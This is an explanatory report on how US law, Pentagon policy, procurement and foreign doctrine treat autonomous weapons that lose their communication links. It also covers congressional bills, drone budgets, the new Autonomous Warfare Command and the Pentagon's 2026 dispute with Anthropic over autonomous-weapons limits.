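The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by 5 December, so the public can't tell how it will treat lost links. The Pentagon released both earlier versions, so the update is more likely to be late than secret, but the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

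The memorandum sets general standards for military AI that the update has to meet, but it does not mention lost communications. Two of the standards conflict when an enemy jams a weapon's link. One requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, no weapon could meet this standard while out of contact, but on a loose reading, an army could meet it by examining the results afterwards and correcting the software before the next launch.

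The other standard is that no company or adversary may be able to disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. It is probably aimed mainly at companies. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. But the standard also covers adversaries, and an adversary with a jammer can disable any drone that stops when it loses its link. Officials could cite this standard to argue that drones should continue without a link, or the one on control to argue that they should stop.

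The update could restore the 2012 rule with little military disadvantage, because a drone that searches for new targets after losing contact needs senior review anyway. The Pentagon could also require every proposal, including those for semi-autonomous weapons, to state what the weapon does when its link fails. Reviewers would then see the design decision that most often determines a weapon's category.

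It is unclear whether the update will tighten or loosen the rules, though the memorandum's call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" suggests loosening. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. They have strong reasons to do so, but even a perfectly reliable drone can be impossible to call off, so their interest in reliability does not by itself ensure that weapons can be recalled. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

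Senator Gallego was more worried, and in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June he warned against an update that shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after a friendly-fire incident or an attack on civilians there. That risk gives an adversary a motive to cause such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon.

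Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked, for example, whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing the weapons had any staff assigned to prevent civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter. None of the questions is about lost communications. Gallego described the existing directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but this is true only in the sense that a weapon must end an engagement it cannot complete within its limits. The directive does not require that a person be able to end the engagement from outside.

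### What Congress may require

The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further than the directive on this point. On 10 June it approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 with a section on autonomous weapons. Most of the section follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026), and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to Liang, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and supply monitoring data to the people in charge. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive.

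These demands seem to require designers to build in a means of intervention, but not to guarantee that it works against every jammer. That would rule out drones with no receiver, like the ones without antennas that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia. It would still allow a drone whose receiver an enemy had jammed. Read literally, the demands would be very hard for any weapon to meet under jamming. They could even affect a drone in its last seconds of homing in on a chosen tank, since nobody can supervise it or take manual control once the link is gone. The committee is very unlikely to have meant that, because the same section urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

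It is also unclear whether a timer would count as a method of termination. If it does, an army could meet that requirement with limits set before launch, although a timer would not give anyone manual control.

The committee also wants weapons to record how they select targets, and it would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both would help engineers find faults, though less so in drones that explode while out of contact, because the explosion destroys their records. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that weapons perform as expected against enemies that adapt, but the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

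The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang describes it as a less detailed text that tells the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The extension responds to worries about AI-generated target lists like the ones used in Iran, but it would do little about a drone that has lost its link, except where planners had used AI to choose its target before launch.

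Neither bill seems to have become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also arranged to attach a contested voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to both armed services committees about the legislation (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists documents for the House bill but no compromise text.

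The disputes that have held up the bill are unrelated to autonomous weapons, so the Senate's demands could still survive in a final version. The Pentagon is not waiting for them before setting up its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin work by October 2027. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command, according to a memo quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

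## How armed forces have made the trade in what they buy and use

Law and policy leave armed forces a lot of choice, so their purchases are useful evidence of how they weigh a weapon that keeps fighting when jammed against one they can call back. The evidence is imperfect because price, domestic politics and the enemy a country expects to fight also affect what it buys.

### Three weapons often cited as victories for control

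In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. A crew fired it towards where they expected an enemy ship to be, up to about 460 kilometres away. On arrival, the missile searched with its own radar and attacked what it found, and the crew had no link to correct it. The navy withdrew it in the early 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

The US Navy withdrew the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile but kept the Harpoon, a shorter-range missile with a similar radar seeker. The usual explanation is that officers did not trust the Tomahawk to hit the right ship. At 880 kilometres an hour, it takes about 31 minutes to fly 460 kilometres. In that time, a target moving at 30 knots could reach any point in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres. If there were one civilian ship per 100 square kilometres, that circle would also contain about 26 of them. The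 Harpoon reaches its maximum range of about 124 kilometres in under nine minutes, so the equivalent circle would contain only about two civilian ships.

But the Soviet fleet, the missile's intended target, had largely ceased to be a threat by then. The 1991 Gulf War had also shown how useful Tomahawks were against targets on land, and a warship has a limited number of launch tubes for both versions. The navy later left the Harpoon, another anti-ship missile, off its newer destroyers, which suggests it saw little need for anti-ship missiles of any kind. Doubts about control probably made the anti-ship Tomahawk easier to give up, but they may not have been the main reason.

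Britain's Brimstone missile is a clearer case. Rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify each target. The original radar-guided missile could not meet that requirement, so its manufacturer added a laser mode to more than 300 missiles.

Even here the rules were not the only reason. The missile's radar searched for armoured vehicles, and the Taliban had no tanks. British crews wanted to hit pickup trucks and motorcycles, often near houses, so they would have needed another way to aim even under looser rules.

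Britain also kept the radar mode. In September 2011 two Tornado aircraft fired 24 Brimstones in that mode at an armoured column in the Libyan desert and reportedly destroyed seven or eight vehicles. The air force used the laser where civilians lived close to the enemy, and let the missiles choose among vehicles when the target was a column of armour in open desert. This is roughly what supporters of limits set before launch recommend.

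Israel's move from the Harpy to the Harop is the weakest of the three examples. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harop in the 2000s from the radar-hunting Harpy and added a camera and a communication link. An operator watches the video, picks the target and can break off the attack. The company advertises this control as an advantage.

However, the camera also made the drone useful against more targets. A Harpy follows a radar's signal, so a radar crew can thwart it by switching the radar off. The Harop can attack a radar that is switched off, a command post or a vehicle. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people. A Harpy could not have singled out the bus. The company went on to offer the Harpy NG, an updated radar hunter, so customers could choose between the two kinds of weapon.

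### Weapons that armed forces bought to work without a link

The US Navy later bought the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) to do much the same job as the retired Tomahawk. It entered service on American bombers in 2018 and on navy fighters in 2019. DARPA began the programme in 2009 because it wanted a missile that depended less on reconnaissance aircraft, network links and satellite positioning, all of which an enemy could disrupt.

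A crew gives LRASM a particular ship to attack. The missile steers around air defences, detects radar signals from ships ahead, and near the end of its flight uses an infrared camera to check that it has found the right one. It can receive updates in flight but does not need them. In a 2013 test off California, the missile lost contact with its operators about halfway to the target, as planned, and then had to pick one ship out of three by itself.

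The Pentagon treats LRASM as semi-autonomous because people choose the ship. Gubrud's objection applies directly, since the missile's software has to recognise that ship among others after a long flight. LRASM's better sensors make this more defensible than it was for the Tomahawk, which had only a radar and a receiver for enemy radar signals to tell a destroyer from a tanker.

The navy probably changed course more because its enemies changed than because its view of control did. When the Soviet fleet faded, a missile that might hit the wrong ship was hard to justify. Once China had built a large fleet and the means to jam American links, the navy was willing to accept that risk again. Congress has shown no sign of objecting. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) includes LRASM among the munitions it would buy under multiyear contracts. The Senate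 Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would spend $1.5 billion on more LRASMs and a related missile for land targets.

Radar-hunting drones have sold steadily for three decades. China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought one model, the Harpy. China has since displayed a very similar drone, the ASN-301, and Taiwan builds one called the Chien Hsiang. These drones need no link because they home in on the target's own transmissions, and few civilian objects send out signals like those of an air-defence radar. Their popularity is evidence that armies will give up control fairly readily when the target profile is narrow, but it is much weaker evidence that armies would do so with drones that look for trucks or people.

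The Kargu-2 is the case people cite most often as proof that an army has used a weapon that chooses targets without a communication link. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, when the UN-recognised government drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The panel said that drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

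The panel's task was to investigate breaches of the UN arms embargo. It showed with good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and it found that the delivery broke the embargo. It did not identify the date, place or victims of any attack that a Kargu-2 made by itself, and it did not publish flight records or software that could show whether a particular drone had a pilot. The remark about data connections may describe a mode the drone offered rather than one its users switched on.

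The case therefore shows only that, if the panel understood the design correctly, a force in combat owned a drone that could attack without a communication link. The manufacturer's denial does not settle how that force used the drone either, because a company can say how it intends customers to operate a drone but may not know what they did in Libya.

### What Ukraine and Russia field

In Ukraine, pilots still choose the targets for most of the drones both armies use. According to Bondar's research for CSIS, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it bought that year. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or about $1,500 each. These were enough for less than 1 per cent of the 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. These figures leave out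 modules that units bought for themselves, and the spread of AI guidance in the spring of 2026 suggests that the share of AI-guided drones has risen since.

Nearly all of this equipment provides terminal guidance, and Ukraine has also bought large numbers of fibre-optic drones. This spending fits the earlier calculation that most of the gain near the front is possible without letting machines select targets.

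Ukraine's reward scheme for its units may also favour drones that stay in contact, although the government did not design it to discourage autonomy. Units earn points for strikes they can document on video, and spend the points on new equipment. A drone that is out of contact sends back no video, so its crew needs a second drone to film the result.

In an Associated Press report from January 2023, the Ukrainian official Mykhailo Fedorov called autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step" and thought they had great potential within six months. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said in the same report that Ukraine's military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons, but that this might change. Almost four years later, the best-known Ukrainian example of full autonomy is still Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed test with ten drones.

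The delay probably means both that commanders are reluctant to give up control and that the software was not good enough. It is unclear whether the prohibition Honchar described still stands, and Ukrainian companies are openly developing drones that would need an exception to it.

Russia has gone further toward weapons that choose targets without a link, with the V2U and the drones it used in Zaporizhzhia, but it has also spent money on links. It has fitted some long-range Shahed drones with cameras and with radio modems that pass signals from drone to drone, so an operator far behind the front can steer one into a moving train. Russian crews have used satellite internet for the same purpose.

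Russia pays for the modems, which suggests it does not consider links obsolete. It appears to want an operator in control whenever possible and software that can continue if the link is lost, which fits Beskrestnov's account of the attack on Kyiv.

The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas. A drone without a radio is lighter and cheaper, and defenders cannot detect it by its transmissions. But its designers have also ruled out recalling it after launch, even when nobody is jamming.

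### What published doctrine says about lost links

Most governments say more about human control in general than about what a weapon should do when it loses contact. Britain comes closest to addressing loss of contact. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It says this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits on how the weapon operates.

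A weapon that loses its link can therefore comply with British policy if its users have set suitable limits beforehand. The policy does not specify which situations call for supervision and which for limits. Officials would have to decide case by case, and would presumably decide differently for a drone over a town than for a missile over the open sea.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Under the principle of governability, people should be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the American principle, which it closely resembles, it does not require the means of deactivation to work under jamming. NATO also has an airworthiness standard for large military drones that requires a plan for losing the command link. That standard covers safe flight, for example returning to base, but not whether the drone may attack.

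China has addressed recall more directly, in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought states should ban: they are lethal, they operate without human control for their whole task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they have indiscriminate effects, and they can evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons with these characteristics as "unacceptable", and described acceptable weapons as ones people can suspend at any time.

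A jammed drone could fit neither description. It is not acceptable, because its operators cannot suspend it whenever they choose. But if its software does not learn, or if a timer shuts it down after ten minutes, it lacks at least one of the five characteristics and the ban would not cover it. China could field a great many weapons of this kind. Its position is also a proposal to other states, and we can infer little from it about the orders that Chinese units receive.

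Israel does not appear to have published a rule for weapons that lose their communication link. It has opposed a new treaty and argued that existing law is sufficient. Its manufacturers offer weapons with and without an operator, so Israeli products are better evidence of what customers will pay for than of Israeli doctrine.

### American money and a new command

The United States has requested far more for uncrewed weapons than Congress seems willing to provide. Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025. DAWG took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved Replicator to Special Operations Command after the programme struggled to meet its targets for getting drones into service.

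DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority.

Less of the $53.6 billion request was for autonomous weapons than the headline figure suggests. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), divides the money as follows.

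| Purpose | Request, billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed systems for use in the air, at sea and on land | 16.85 | 31 per cent |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.40 | 27 per cent |
| Logistics under attack | 13.53 | 25 per cent |
| Software and controls that let machines work together | 4.50 | 8 per cent |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.32 | 8 per cent |

More than half of the request would go to logistics and shooting down drones. The largest item would buy uncrewed systems, but the overview does not separate piloted systems from those that choose targets. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covered all the department's uncrewed efforts, including maintenance. The request is therefore poor evidence of how much control the Pentagon is willing to give up.

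Congress had granted none of the $53.6 billion by late November. The House committee's bill would give DAWG the $1 billion from the regular budget, which is more than four times what it received in 2026 but less than 2 per cent of the plan (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress had run out of time for a reconciliation bill, Beinart reported on 23 November (*Coons*, 2026). Congress had not settled the regular budget for 2027 either.

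In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. The Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests for various programmes into the annual bill. It did not object to drones, which were among its priorities. If DAWG gets a small fraction of its request, the reason will have more to do with budget procedure than with fear of weapons that nobody can recall.

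The Pentagon's priorities are clearer. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it would cut conventional weapons to protect money for drones if budget reconciliation failed. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems.

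Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a headquarters led by a four-star officer and holding some of the powers of a separate armed service. It would both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers could change designs quickly. According to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), a team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and each existing service will set up a component of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a command for autonomous systems in June.

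Faster updates would help against new decoys but leave less time for testing. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes from an internal memo, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange". It does not mention supervision or recall, though a mission statement can't cover everything. The commander will answer for speed and cost under the mission, but for control only under the directive, which the Pentagon is rewriting.

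### What the contracts ask for

Public contract documents contain more about surviving jamming than about stopping an attack. In November 2024 the Pentagon chose companies for two kinds of Replicator software. One was meant to keep drone networks connected despite interference, and the other was to let hundreds of drones work together with less human direction. Buying both was a hedge, because the second matters most when the first fails.

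Weapons for American infantry resemble those Ukraine buys. The Marine Corps gave Anduril a contract for the Bolt-M, a small attack drone with terminal guidance. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function for its Switchblade that lets the operator abandon an attack shortly before impact, but the function needs a working communication link.

In January 2026 DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, opened a $100 million contest for software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. In this approach, which the budget overview calls "intent-based tasking", the commander states the goal and the limits, and the software decides which drone does what. This could make it easier to set good limits before launch, but it could also leave the commander unsure what the software has understood. If jamming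 then cuts the link, nobody can correct a misunderstanding.

The budget overview contains no requirement that a person be able to supervise or abort an attack. This is unsurprising in a budget document, and classified contracts may contain such requirements. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, told a conference in September that all its systems were classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the drones the Pentagon is buying can be recalled. Marks also said that a special forces group he visited was using six to eight different drone systems, each of which required different skills. An operator who has to remember which controller sends the abort command may be slow to send it even when the link works.

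### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon also disagreed with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who may set limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude AI models were running on the Pentagon's classified networks. In January Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

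Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. But he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that the armed forces must already obey the law, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations they may carry out. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the exception would not have blocked anything the Pentagon then wanted to do, so the dispute was over principle and future uses. Officials also worried that a supplier's restrictions might interfere with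 operations during an emergency.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

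Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had less to do with jammed drones than the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" suggests, because Claude runs on servers and a drone that has lost contact could not use it. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, defended its deal by saying that it would provide its models only through the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon would need software on board.

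That argument is fair for a small drone in flight, but it does not cover a model that draws up a target list on a server and passes it to drones that then fly without a link. The list is finished before the jamming starts, and how carefully people check it matters more than where the software runs.

Amodei's objection is also narrower than the ICRC's because it concerns reliability. Engineers could in time meet it by building better models, but those would not restore the ability to recall a weapon. The Pentagon treated a supplier's power to refuse much as it treats an enemy's jammer, as something that could stop its weapons at the wrong moment.

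Anthropic was willing to work on armed drones within its limits. Bloomberg reported in March that the company had entered the Pentagon's swarm contest. It proposed that Claude would translate a commander's orders and coordinate the drones but not select targets, and that people could monitor the swarm and stop it if necessary. Under heavy jamming, people would lose the ability to monitor and stop the swarm before other parts of the design failed.
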